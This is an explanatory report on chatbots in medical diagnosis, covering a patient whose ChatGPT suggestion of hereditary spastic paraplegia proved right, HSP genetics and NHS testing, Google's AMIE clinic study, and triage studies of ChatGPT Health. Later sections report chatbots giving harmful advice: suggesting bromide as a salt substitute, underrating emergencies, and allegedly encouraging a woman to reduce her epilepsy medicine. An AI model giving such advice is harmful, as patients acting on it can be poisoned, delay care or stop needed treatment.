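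Before anyone asks the chatbot, the odds that a patient has the disease are about 1 to 5,000. The chatbot names the disease 16 times as often for people who have it as for people who don't (80% against 5%), so its suggestion raises the odds to about 1 to 312. The sign is 45 times as common in people who have the disease (90% against 2%), so finding it raises the odds to about 1 to 7.

At that point a test may be worth doing. If the GP tested everyone who came with the suggestion, they would need about 313 tests to find each patient with the disease. Testing only those with the sign takes about eight. But more than a quarter of the patients with the disease get no test, because the chatbot didn't name it or the GP didn't find the sign.

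The chance of disease needed to justify a test depends on the test and on what the result could change. A cheap blood test for a treatable condition such as vitamin B12 deficiency may be reasonable at one chance in 300. Sequencing a patient's genes costs more and can produce confusing results, and doctors have no treatment that slows HSP. But a chance of one in eight is high for a serious disease, and a diagnosis can end a long search, help the patient's relatives, and spare her treatment for illnesses she doesn't have.

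The result depends heavily on who the patients are. Among patients who are slowly losing the ability to walk, rather than those with tiredness and tingling, perhaps 200 in 100,000 have the disease. With the same chatbot and the same examination, the final figure is 59% instead of 13%. Tesoriere was closer to this group, since she had been losing the ability to walk and her doctors had failed to find a cause. A GP who dismissed her suggestion because HSP is rare in the whole population would have been using the wrong base rate.

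The example also assumes that the examination adds new information. If the patient has already told the chatbot about her exaggerated reflexes, they may be the reason it named the disease. The GP will then find exaggerated reflexes in many of the patients for whom the suggestion was wrong. If 40% of them have the sign, rather than 2%, the chance of disease after the examination is only 0.7%. Tesoriere had typed her reflexes into ChatGPT, so confirming them would have told her GP little about whether it was right. Her childhood limp and the order in which her symptoms appeared would have been more useful, unless she had told ChatGPT about them too.

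### The genetics of hereditary spastic paraplegia

Researchers have linked more than 80 genes to HSP, according to *Natural history in hereditary spastic paraplegias*, a 2026 Austrian study of more than 126 patients. Faults in these genes can disrupt how nerve fibres transport materials, how cells produce energy or how they handle fats. The longest fibres seem to be affected first, which would explain why symptoms are usually worse in the legs than in the arms.

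People can inherit HSP in four ways:

- **Dominant:** one faulty copy of the gene is enough, and each child of an affected parent has a one-in-two chance of inheriting it.
- **Recessive:** a person needs a faulty copy from both parents, who are usually healthy carriers. Each of their children has a one-in-four chance of inheriting both.
- **X-linked:** the gene is on the X chromosome, so the disease mainly affects boys and men, who have only one copy.
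- **Mitochondrial:** the fault is in the small amount of DNA that children get only from their mother.

NHS Wales explains that most people with the pure form of HSP have a faulty gene from one parent (dominant inheritance), while people with the complicated form usually have one from each (recessive inheritance). Recessive types tend to start earlier, in childhood or young adulthood, and dominant types usually start in adulthood, according to *Establishing Diagnostic and Differential Diagnostic Criteria for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis*, a review of how to tell similar nerve diseases apart. Tesoriere has the complicated form and limped as a child, so hers is probably recessive, though nobody has published which gene is involved. If hers is recessive, the absence of HSP in earlier generations of her family would have been little reason to doubt the chatbot's suggestion.

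These rules have many exceptions. In a review of why HSP is hard to diagnose genetically, Kumar and Saputra point out that a fault in the same gene can be dominant in one family and recessive in another. Some patients have a mutation that neither parent carries.

NHS Wales puts the proportion of patients with complicated disease at 10%, but *Expanding the genetic and clinical landscapes of hereditary spastic paraplegia (HSP)*, a study of 103 Iranian families, found it in 50 (78%) of the 64 patients who received a specific genetic diagnosis. Marriage between relatives is more common in Iran than in Britain and makes recessive disease more likely, which probably accounts for much of the difference. Among those 50 patients, 42% had symptoms in their arms, 28% had damage to nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, and the average age at onset was about 15. Tesoriere's weak arms and early limp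 are therefore ordinary features of complicated HSP, though the disease is rare.

Estimates of how common HSP is vary widely. The Austrian study gives a worldwide figure of 3.6 people per 100,000. *Genetic landscape of hereditary spastic paraplegias in the Korean population* reports 9.6 in Spain and 7.4 in Norway, but between 0.1 and 0.9 in East Asian populations. At 3.6 per 100,000, about 2,500 people in the UK would have HSP, and roughly one GP practice in three would have a patient with it, assuming 10,000 people per practice. The true number may be higher. In South Korea, the number of diagnosed cases rose from 168 in 2010 to 861 in 2023. An inherited disease can't become more common that fast, so doctors must have been missing many cases or recording them as something else.

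### How the NHS tests for it

NHS Wales says the diagnosis is based on a thorough examination and typical symptoms, with genetic testing in some cases. Doctors first have to exclude other causes of stiff, weak legs, such as multiple sclerosis and cerebral palsy. An MRI scan of the brain and spine can show the scars of multiple sclerosis or something pressing on the spinal cord. Doctors may also take fluid from around the spinal cord through a needle in the lower back, because in multiple sclerosis this fluid often contains signs of inflammation. Cerebral palsy comes from an early brain injury that doesn't progress, so steadily worsening symptoms make it less likely. Motor neurone disease (amyotrophic lateral sclerosis) can cause similar stiffness but usually gets worse much faster.

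England has a national directory of the genetic tests NHS doctors can request and who is eligible for each. The Genomics Education Programme's *Presentation*, a guide for doctors with a patient who may have HSP, says they should request test R60 if symptoms began in adulthood and R61 if they began in childhood. The guide refers doctors in Wales to separate arrangements.

For the childhood test, the laboratory sequences either the patient's whole genome or the exome, the part that contains the instructions for making proteins. It then checks only the genes on an approved list, as Genomics England explains. For the adult test, laboratories have used a much wider list by default since April 2026, according to Genomics England's *Hereditary spastic paraplegia, adult onset*. WMGL's *Neurology Genomic testing*, from an NHS laboratory in Birmingham, describes this list as combining several older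 ones, including those for inherited problems with balance and for involuntary movements. The change makes sense because HSP overlaps with these disorders, and a doctor who picked the wrong narrow list could miss the faulty gene.

It is unclear which kind of test Tesoriere had. She lives in Wales and got her result before the English change, and whether her disease counts as childhood or adult onset depends on whether the limp was its first symptom. GPs usually refer such patients to a neurologist or a clinical geneticist, who requests the test, so a specialist may have been involved even though the coverage mentions only her GP. She got her result within about two months of asking ChatGPT, which is quick for a test of many genes.

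### What a negative or uncertain result means

A negative genetic test does not rule out HSP. Sequencing confirms a genetic cause in only about 30% of patients, according to *Genetic Evaluation of Hereditary Spastic Paraplegia*, which cites a study of 1,550 people. The Iranian researchers confirmed a cause in 62%. Patients without a confirmed cause may have a fault in a gene not yet linked to HSP, a kind of mutation that the test can't detect, or a different disease.

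In the invented example, 14.4 patients with the disease and 100 without it were tested. If the test confirms only 30% of true cases and never gives a false positive, it finds about four patients. About ten others with the disease test negative, along with the 100 who don't have it. A patient who tests negative would still have a 9% chance of having the disease, compared with 13% before the test. A GP who told her that the test had proved the chatbot wrong would falsely reassure her.

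Laboratories also find changes whose effect they don't know. Everyone has many small differences in their genes, most of them harmless. When a laboratory finds one in a gene linked to HSP, it compares it with changes seen in other patients and in healthy people, and estimates whether it would damage the protein the gene encodes. If the evidence strongly suggests that the change causes disease, the laboratory reports it as pathogenic or likely pathogenic. If the evidence is weak or contradictory, it reports a "variant of uncertain significance".

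An uncertain variant does not confirm a diagnosis, but testing the patient's parents can help show whether it is the cause. If a healthy older parent has the same change in a gene that causes dominant HSP, the change is less likely to be the cause, although some people with a faulty gene have few symptoms or none. For a recessive type, the laboratory has to check that the patient inherited one faulty copy from each parent rather than two faults in the same copy. Sometimes doctors can only wait until researchers find the same change in other patients. Repeating the analysis after a few years can be worthwhile because the Genomics England gene list for adult HSP is updated. It has had ten approved versions, the latest in August 2026.

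All the reports describe Tesoriere's test as confirming HSP, but none gives the laboratory's classification. Her doctors probably had a clear result. If the laboratory had found only an uncertain variant, the test would not have confirmed HSP.

### Did an infection cause the mutation?

The agency interview's claim that an MRSA infection caused Tesoriere's mutation when she was three days old is almost certainly wrong. *Evidence of Dual Molecular Diagnosis of a Young Male Patient* and the review of similar nerve diseases both attribute HSP to inherited mutations or to new ones in people with no family history, and neither mentions infection as a cause.

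The main problem is timing. A new mutation can affect the whole body if it occurs in the egg, the sperm or the fertilised egg. If it occurs a little later, in an early embryo, the person can be a mosaic, with the mutation in only some cells, and doctors have found a few such cases of HSP. A three-day-old baby already has an enormous number of cells. To cause HSP, the infection would have had to damage the same gene in a large share of her nerve cells. For an ordinary genetic test to find the change, it would also have to be in her blood or saliva cells. Severe infection and inflammation can damage DNA, but the damage varies haphazardly from cell to cell. If she has a recessive type, the infection would have had to disable both copies of the gene.

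She may well have had the infection. Bacteria can destroy a newborn's hip joint, so a doctor might once have linked MRSA to her hip, and she or the reporter might later have connected the infection with the gene. But Herbert quotes her as saying that she was born without a hip socket, and doesn't mention an infection. Or doctors may have told her the mutation was new in her family, and someone assumed that an illness soon after birth had caused it. Her medical records aren't public, so both explanations are guesses.

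The mistake could matter to her relatives. They would have no reason to worry about carrying a mutation that came from an infection, but if she inherited it, some of them may be carriers, and a clinical geneticist could explain what that means for their children.

### The Boston clinic study

Google has tested a more organised way of bringing a chatbot's suggestions to a doctor. Its chatbot, AMIE, interviewed patients at a large primary care practice in Boston before they saw a doctor, who received the transcript. Researchers from Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center published the study as a preprint, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, in March 2026, and The Lancet published it in October.

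The patients had booked urgent appointments for a single new complaint between April and November 2025. The researchers excluded emergencies, pregnant women and anyone with a mental health complaint. Of 114 patients who started, 100 finished the conversation and 98 also attended their appointment. AMIE ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 models. It asked questions, summarised the answers so the patient could correct them, and then listed possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor.

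A doctor watched every conversation live over a video call and could stop it if the patient was in danger or distress, if AMIE might cause harm, or if the patient asked. No doctor had to stop a conversation. Afterwards the same doctor talked to the patient and corrected any errors. The preprint mentions three conversations in which the doctor stepped in with a remark. In one, AMIE had mistaken a past operation for a future one. The other two concerned symptoms of a possible emergency and when to seek urgent help.

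The published paper seems to report more corrections or additions. Supervisors corrected or added to as many as six conversations, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports one invented statement and five conversations in which clinical information was added. A doctor also rated one conversation "somewhat harmful" because the chatbot, AMIE, had listed a possible cancer, which made the patient anxious.

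Eight weeks after each appointment, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's suggestions read the patient's records and settled on a final diagnosis. Two of the three then compared it with AMIE's list:

| Where the final diagnosis appeared | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First on AMIE's list | 55 of 98 | 56% |
| Among the first three | 73 of 98 | 75% |
| Among the first seven | 88 of 98 | 90% |

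These are good results for a program that couldn't examine anyone or read their medical records. But the patient's doctor had usually received AMIE's list before the appointment, and in 52 cases no test confirmed the final diagnosis. If the list influenced the doctor's diagnosis, AMIE would appear more accurate than it was. AMIE did slightly better in those 52 cases than in the 46 with a confirming test, although the untested cases may have been easier.

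AMIE became more confident as conversations went on, whether or not it was right, so its confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy. When its early suggestions were wrong, asking more questions did not usually improve them. A GP therefore learns little more from a patient saying that the chatbot seemed certain than from the suggestion itself.

The study had no comparison group of patients who saw a doctor without talking to AMIE first, so it can't show that the chatbot improved anyone's care. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study, and many of the researchers work for Google. One of them announced the publication on Google's website in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026). The headline is more hopeful than the evidence about these relationships, which comes from surveys and interviews with people who had agreed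 to take part. Hits Radio reports that the researchers conclude the evidence does not yet support using such a chatbot without a doctor's supervision.

Google has since moved to a stronger design. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces a randomised study across the United States with Included Health, which provides medical care online.

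The results are weak evidence about patients like Tesoriere, who had many symptoms rather than one new complaint. Many people with a disease like hers would also need more than eight weeks to get a final diagnosis.

### What GPs think of patients who bring chatbot answers

Rebeccah Tomlinson, the Cardiff GP whom Herbert interviewed, welcomes patients who have looked things up. She said their information helps her understand what they are thinking and guide the discussion. This is useful even when the suggestion is wrong, because a patient who asks about HSP may be afraid of ending up in a wheelchair, and a GP who knows that can address the fear as well as the symptoms.

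The researchers interviewed the ten Boston doctors who had seen the most patients in the study. The doctors said that patients who had searched their symptoms online brought scattered facts that didn't apply to them, while those who had talked to AMIE seemed better prepared, with a clear account of their illness and questions ready. The doctors compared AMIE's notes to those of a third-year medical student, which suggests that the histories were fairly good but the diagnoses still needed checking.

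Doctors who had read the transcript found it helpful in 33 of 44 cases, and in 25 they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did in the appointment. But in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, doctors had not managed to read it beforehand. A GP with ten minutes per patient may have the same trouble with several pages of ChatGPT answers. A one-page summary of symptoms, dates and previous test results would be easier to use than the whole conversation.

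The doctors who supervised the conversations were more worried. They thought a chatbot might encourage patients' health anxiety and that its long lists could be too broad in complicated cases. They also warned that doctors might anchor on its suggestions. A GP who isn't swayed by the word "anxiety" in a patient's notes could still be misled by a confidently worded paragraph about HSP. It is probably safest for doctors to take the history before reading the chatbot's answer.

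Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the Royal College of GPs, welcomed research with real patients but pointed out that a doctor had closely supervised every conversation. She told Hits Radio that the study therefore can't show how safe the chatbot would be without that supervision. She also argued that GPs know their patients' history and circumstances, and that AI should support this relationship rather than replace it. Tesoriere's experience complicates that argument, because no doctor seems to have put her whole history together.

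Robert Wachter, who heads the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, expects AI to do more good than harm in healthcare. But he told Michigan Public about a patient with testicular cancer whom a chatbot had advised to try ivermectin, a drug for parasites. He worried mainly that the patient might miss effective treatment for a curable disease. A GP can address that risk only if the patient mentions the advice, which is another reason not to make patients feel foolish for asking a chatbot.

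### Consultation time and needless tests

The best evidence on time comes from the randomised trial in China by Tao, Zhou and colleagues, in which a chatbot called PreA interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* reports that the researchers analysed 2,069 patients. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes when patients had used PreA and 4.41 minutes when they hadn't, a difference of about 76 seconds. Patients spent about three and a half minutes with the chatbot, so only the doctors saved time. Patients who used PreA also rated communication with the doctor as easier, at 3.99 out of 5 compared with 3.44.

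British GPs probably won't save as much time when patients arrive with ChatGPT answers. PreA gave specialists a report with the patient's history and suggested diagnoses and tests, while doctors in the comparison group got only the patient's age and sex. A patient who brings a list of eight possible diseases may need a longer appointment, because the GP has to explain why most of them are unlikely. Some of the Boston doctors found even AMIE's reports inefficient, because the reports arrived at a different time from the rest of the doctors' preparation and made them review the same patient twice.

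The Boston study also gives some reason to worry about needless tests. AMIE wrote a plan of tests and treatment for each patient, which the researchers showed to neither patients nor doctors. Specialists in internal medicine then compared these plans with the doctors' own, without being told which was which. They found no significant difference in safety or appropriateness, but judged the doctors' plans more practical and better value for money. AMIE knew less about each patient, so it considered more diseases, which take more tests to rule out. A patient who asks her GP for every test on a chatbot's list may likewise be asking for more than she needs.

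None of these studies counted how many extra tests GPs order because of chatbots, or how many of those tests find a disease. Judging whether diagnoses like Tesoriere's are worth the cost would require both numbers.

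## When chatbots miss emergencies or give harmful advice

Tesoriere took ChatGPT's suggestion to a GP, who could have rejected it. Many people act on a chatbot's reply without showing it to anyone, so a wrong reply can hurt them directly. It can lead someone with a serious illness to think the symptoms are harmless, or frighten someone with a minor complaint. It can also recommend a harmful treatment or encourage someone to stop a treatment they need. Researchers have measured how often chatbots overstate or understate urgency, but the best-known evidence of harmful treatment advice comes from individual cases.

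### The ChatGPT Health study

On 7 January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT that can draw on a user's medical records, in the United States. Two days later, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing whether it could judge how urgently a patient needed care. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) report that the tool failed to direct patients to hospital in just over half of its answers about emergencies.

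The researchers wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine. Each had one version with only symptoms and history, and another that added findings such as blood tests and pulse rate. They ran each of these 60 cases 16 times, producing 960 replies. Between runs they changed the patient's race and sex, whether the patient mentioned an obstacle to getting care, and whether the patient passed on someone else's opinion, such as a friend saying the symptoms were nothing serious.

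To set the correct urgency, one of the researchers collected guidelines from 58 professional bodies. Three doctors then independently chose from four levels, from staying at home to going to an emergency department immediately. They agreed closely, scoring 0.90 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, but all three were also authors of the paper. In half of the cases they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The results for the other half, which had a single right answer, were:

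| Correct advice | Replies | Right | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to an emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

ChatGPT Health underestimated the patient's illness in 33 of 64 replies, the widely reported 51.6%, but all 64 were about just two illnesses. One patient had an asthma attack that an inhaler had only partly relieved. The other had diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. ChatGPT Health underestimated the asthma in 28 of 32 replies and the ketoacidosis in five of 32.

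In a separate test with stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a tear in the main artery from the heart, ChatGPT chose the emergency department in all 128 replies. "When there was a textbook medical emergency, ChatGPT got it right," said Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, in Riddle's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). Adding these replies to the other 64 lowers the share of missed emergencies from 51.6% to 17%. The researchers chose which illnesses to include, so neither figure is a rate for emergencies in general.

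ChatGPT Health's replies often mentioned the danger but then discounted it. One reply about the asthma patient described the raised carbon dioxide in the blood as an early sign of poor breathing, but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. ChatGPT Health missed the ketoacidosis only when the message included blood results, some of which were normal. Similarly, for a patient with suicidal thoughts, a banner offering a crisis line appeared in all 16 replies when the message contained only symptoms. It appeared in none of the 16 when the message also included normal blood tests, which are almost no help in judging suicide risk.

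A comment from a friend or relative made replies in borderline cases more likely to change level (13.3%, up from 3.3%), though most stayed within the range the doctors accepted.

### OpenAI's reply and a retest

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The company also told Pulse that it welcomed independent research and was continually updating the model.

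Bower's objection has some merit. In their standard message, which they published in full, Ramaswamy and colleagues asked ChatGPT Health for a short explanation and a single letter from A to D, and told it to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first. The researchers argue that real patients leave things out, so the results would probably be no better in ordinary use. The Oxford trial supports their argument, but a chatbot that can ask questions may recover some of the missing details.

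Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the format mattered. They work in Australia, where ChatGPT Health was not available, so they gave the 60 cases to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4. They used the original wording and also a version rewritten to sound like a patient, with the same facts. A doctor checked the rewritten cases. The results for the asthma and ketoacidosis cases were:

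| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Not sent to an emergency department |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with an explanation | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Patient's own style | Free text | 50.0% |
| Patient's own style | One letter only | 20.8% |

The models did worst in the format closest to ordinary use, but every free-text answer that counted as a miss told the patient to see a doctor the same day. The four-level scale had no same-day option, so the scorers put that advice under "within 24–48 hours". For the ketoacidosis patient without blood results, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones at once, being seen that day, and going to an emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't measure them. A doctor reviewed one such answer and one about asthma, and judged both safe.

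The asthma case's "emergency" label is also open to dispute. The version with only symptoms kept that label even though the researchers had removed the oxygen, carbon dioxide and breathing measurements that made the other version worrying. The reviewing doctor did not think this version clearly needed an emergency department. Without that case, the six models made no mistakes on the remaining emergencies when they answered the original message by giving a letter.

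The 51.6% therefore probably exaggerates how often ChatGPT Health would give dangerous advice in an emergency. But the retest doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe. The Mount Sinai team tested it when it ran on a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, and the Australian team used only one of the 16 variants of each case. On those same variants, ChatGPT Health had missed one of four emergencies, too few cases to compare it with the other models. "See a doctor within 24–48 hours" is poor advice for someone whose asthma is getting worse, however the researchers arrived at their percentage.

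### Warren Tierney

Warren Tierney, a 37-year-old former psychologist from Killarney in Ireland, developed a sore throat in 2025 and then had trouble swallowing. According to the Indian outlet Mathrubhumi, he told the Daily Mail that he consulted ChatGPT instead of a doctor, and that it called cancer "highly unlikely". Months later, doctors found that he had stage-four cancer of the oesophagus, the tube that carries food to the stomach. Al-Sibai's *License to Kill* draws on the same interview. *Family in plea for cancer treatment support*, in the local Killarney Advertiser, also reports the diagnosis and describes his partner Evelyn Dore's appeal for treatment in Germany at about €40,000 a session.

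The accounts disagree about whether he saw a doctor first. MedBound Times' *A Father Trusted AI Over Doctors* reports that a hospital had already sent him home with tablets for acid reflux. If so, ChatGPT would have reinforced a doctor's mistake rather than replaced a doctor. But the same article wrongly says he is from the UK, so it may be wrong about the hospital too.

ChatGPT may well have been right that cancer was unlikely, since most men of 37 with a sore throat don't have it. But trouble swallowing is a recognised warning sign of oesophageal cancer, and a GP should arrange an urgent investigation even though most patients with this symptom turn out to have something else. People can need to see a doctor even when cancer is unlikely, so someone who asks only whether they have cancer may be too reassured by the answer. Nobody has published the whole conversation, so it is unclear whether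 ChatGPT also advised him to see a doctor. The model was probably GPT-4o, the default at the time.

Tierney also attributed the delay to a "systemic male belief" that he didn't need medical attention, which had nothing to do with ChatGPT. It is also impossible to tell whether his cancer had already spread when he first asked about it. The OECD's register of AI incidents gives a simpler account. Its AI-generated entry, *ChatGPT's Misleading Medical Advice Delays Cancer Diagnosis*, calls the harm "indirect" but then states that using ChatGPT "directly contributed" to it.

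### False alarms and health anxiety

In December 2025 the British emergency medicine blog St Emlyn's published *Your Patient Already Asked ChatGPT*, in which the emergency doctor Stevan Bruijns described a patient with chest pain. ChatGPT had convinced the man that he was having a heart attack. A tracing of his heart showed no clear sign of one, and a blood test for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, was negative. Bruijns concluded that the pain did not come from the man's heart, but the patient wanted to know why ChatGPT had been "so certain".

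Going to hospital with chest pain was sensible, so if ChatGPT recommended it, that part of its advice was good. But the patient kept trusting the reply after doctors had results that ChatGPT didn't have. Bruijns considered asking such patients to type their results into the chatbot, but thought it might raise new worries. He prefers to tell them how likely a heart attack is now, and what would change his mind.

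Tesoriere also refused to accept a doctor's explanation after a test came back clear, and she was right. A doctor can't tell these two patients apart by how convinced they are. Asking whether the tests could have found the disease is more useful. A heart tracing and a troponin test check directly for a heart attack, though doctors sometimes need to repeat them. An MRI scan, however, can't show a faulty gene.

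False alarms were the more common error in the Mount Sinai study. ChatGPT Health recommended more care than necessary in 64.8% of replies about patients who could have stayed at home. It usually suggested a routine appointment and never sent these patients to an emergency department. The rate was 34.4% when it was given test results and examination findings, and 95.3% when it was given only symptoms. Most people at home know only their symptoms, so it would probably tell a user with a mild sore throat to see a doctor. One unnecessary appointment does little harm, but millions of people ask ChatGPT about their health, so the unnecessary appointments could add up.

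A small British comparison, *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, showed a similar pattern. ChatGPT and Gemini recommended hospital for all five emergency cases. The NHS 111 online symptom checker missed one, a sudden form of glaucoma that can cause blindness, and recommended a call with a nurse. But both chatbots overestimated the urgency of a kidney infection that the NHS checker rated correctly. Five emergencies are too few to show which tool is safer.

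A reply can also frighten a user without giving wrong advice. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) gives the example of a user who told GPT-5.5 only that they felt dizzy. The model advised lying down, then listed about a dozen reasons to call an ambulance, mentioning strokes and heart problems. It then listed some common causes, including low blood sugar and anxiety, and asked only at the end whether the room was spinning and whether the user had eaten. A doctor would have started with those questions, and the answers might have made most of the list unnecessary.

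Such a list could be especially hard on people with health anxiety, a persistent fear of serious illness that reassurance relieves only for a while. Someone with this fear may keep asking about the same symptom, and a chatbot will answer every time, at any hour. It is much less certain whether this makes the condition worse. The triage studies counted recommendations but did not measure fear, and the Boston clinic study excluded people with mental health complaints. Bruijns notes that research on patients who searched the web found mostly positive effects, because doctors could build on what the patients had read. He suspects chatbots are different because their answers sound so confident.

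Women already diagnosed with anxiety face a further risk, because their doctors could take a chatbot's list of serious diseases as evidence of anxiety if they bring one in.

### Harmful advice on treatment

In August 2025 doctors published a case report about a 60-year-old man who had poisoned himself with bromide. According to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, he wanted to remove chloride from his diet, which meant giving up table salt (sodium chloride). He said ChatGPT had told him chloride could be replaced with bromide, so he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months.

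He arrived at an emergency department believing that his neighbour was poisoning him, and later began to hallucinate. Doctors could easily have blamed psychiatric illness alone, but his blood tests appeared to show high chloride with normal sodium, which turned out to be a false reading caused by the bromide. He recovered with fluids and an antipsychotic, and told the doctors about ChatGPT only once his mind had cleared.

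The doctors never saw his conversation. Judging by the dates, he used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. When they asked GPT-3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer also included bromide, with a note that context mattered but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so the model may have given a reasonable answer about chemistry when the man meant to ask about food.

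OpenAI referred Live Science to its terms, under which its services are not for diagnosis or treatment and users should not rely on a reply as their only source of facts. A spokesperson said the company trains its products to encourage people to seek professional advice.

The death of Bowen Wan, a Seattle woman with severe epilepsy, led to a lawsuit against OpenAI. Her parents allege that ChatGPT misled her and encouraged her to reduce her medicine. The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026), which reprints a New York Times article, reports that ChatGPT also reassured her about warning signs. Doctors said reducing the medicine in this way was unsafe and could trigger seizures. She died of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, the death of a person with epilepsy for which doctors find no other cause.

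No court has ruled on the parents' claims. It may be hard to prove what caused Wan's death, because people who take their medicine as prescribed also die this way, although poorly controlled seizures make it more likely. Wan was lonely and had lost her job, and in 2025 she sent ChatGPT an average of more than 1,500 messages a week. Tests that score a single reply, like those in the Mount Sinai study, would not detect a problem that develops over months of conversation.

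Both patients could act on a chatbot's reply without approval, since anyone can buy a chemical online or stop taking a tablet. Stopping epilepsy medicine suddenly can cause dangerous seizures, even in people who have not had one for a long time, so doctors plan and supervise any reduction. A patient who thinks she was wrongly diagnosed with epilepsy, as Tesoriere's neurologist told her she had been, also needs that supervision.

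### How often experts judge the answers wrong

Weaver's *Here's how often AI ‘doctors’ get things wrong, according to human experts* (2026), published by the American television station FOX 4 on 25 June 2026, is probably based on a Pennsylvania State University study, which its researchers were presenting at a conference in Montreal that week. Penn State's *Calling Doctor GPT* reports 76% accuracy as the main finding, so about one answer in four was inaccurate.

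The answers studied in *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) came from a week-long competition in autumn 2024. Thirty-four students and staff asked chatbots about real or imagined health problems and submitted 212 answers. Nine doctors split these up and rated each from 0 to 5 for accuracy and for harm. The researchers counted an answer as accurate if it scored at least 3 for accuracy, and as harmful if it scored at least 3 for harm.

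| Model | Answers | Accurate | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 | 84.6% | 19.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 40 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 140 | 73.6% | 32.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6 | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| All | 212 | 76.2% | 32.7% |

The overall figure mostly reflects Gemini 1.5 Pro, which produced two-thirds of the answers. GPT-4o, the model Tesoriere probably used, gave four inaccurate answers out of 26, a sample so small that its true rate could be a good deal higher or lower. GPT-3.5 gave seven inaccurate answers and 15 harmful ones, so the doctors must have rated at least eight of its answers as both accurate and harmful. This can happen when an answer states the facts correctly but leaves out a warning. The chatbots' worst areas included neurology, the specialty that covers Tesoriere's disease.

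The competition offered prizes for the best answers and $1,000 for the most harmful, so some participants had a reason to look for questions the chatbot would answer badly. Only one doctor rated each answer, and another might have disagreed. No doctors answered the same questions, so the study itself can't support Penn State's claim that the error rate was roughly double that of human doctors.

Another study used harder questions and found a worse rate. In February 2025, researchers put 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance to ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI and Grok. Two experts in each subject rated 49.6% of the answers problematic, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. But the researchers had written the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, as BMJ Group's *Half of answers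 to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* explains. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often chatbots mislead someone who describes a symptom.

### Whether newer models do better

Newer models are probably better at recognising emergencies, though the improvement is uneven. *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD* used the details of 37 emergency department patients and found that ChatGPT 3.5 gave unsafe advice in 41% of cases, compared with 22% for ChatGPT 4.0.

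Hua and colleagues tested 11 more recent models in 2026. They rebuilt real medical questions and conversations as a series of messages in which the patient gradually reveals more, and checked whether the advice suited what the patient had revealed so far. These are some of the results when the models received only the patient's words:

| Model | Missed a need for urgent care | Urged urgent care wrongly | Recommended seeing a professional too soon or unnecessarily |
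|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5.9% | 26.6% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15.7% | 18.3% | 43.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.6% | 10.1% | 34.1% |
| Gemini Pro | 45.1% | 2.8% | 6.5% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | 86.3% | 1.8% | 30.9% |

The models that missed the fewest urgent cases tended to raise the most false alarms. HuatuoGPT-o1 did worst on urgent cases despite being designed for medicine. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini missed five fewer urgent cases than GPT-5.5, but the test included only 51. When the researchers added a short instruction to be brief, safe and clear about what to do, GPT-5.5 missed 9.8% of urgent cases instead of 15.7%, but it recommended professional care too readily in 56.9% of cases, up from 43.1%.

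GPT-5.5 also helped write the test cases and classified every model's answers, which could have affected the scores. Two people checked a sample of 120 classifications and agreed with at least 95% of them on whether the advice was urgent.

Chatbots missed fewer psychiatric emergencies. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), they underestimated the urgency in 23 of 415 replies (5.5%), each time recommending an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. In those replies, they often recognised that the person was getting much worse but treated the absence of active suicidal intent as a reason to wait, much as ChatGPT Health had treated the asthma patient's ability to speak in full sentences.

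Chatbots still often fail to ask for missing information. When a message in the *CARE-Bench* test was too vague to judge, the 11 models asked for more detail as their main response only 19.0% of the time, or 33.5% with the added instruction. They most often advised a non-urgent visit to a doctor, which is fairly safe advice for someone who hasn't yet seen one but little help to a woman whose doctor has already blamed her symptoms on anxiety.

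## How much the success stories prove

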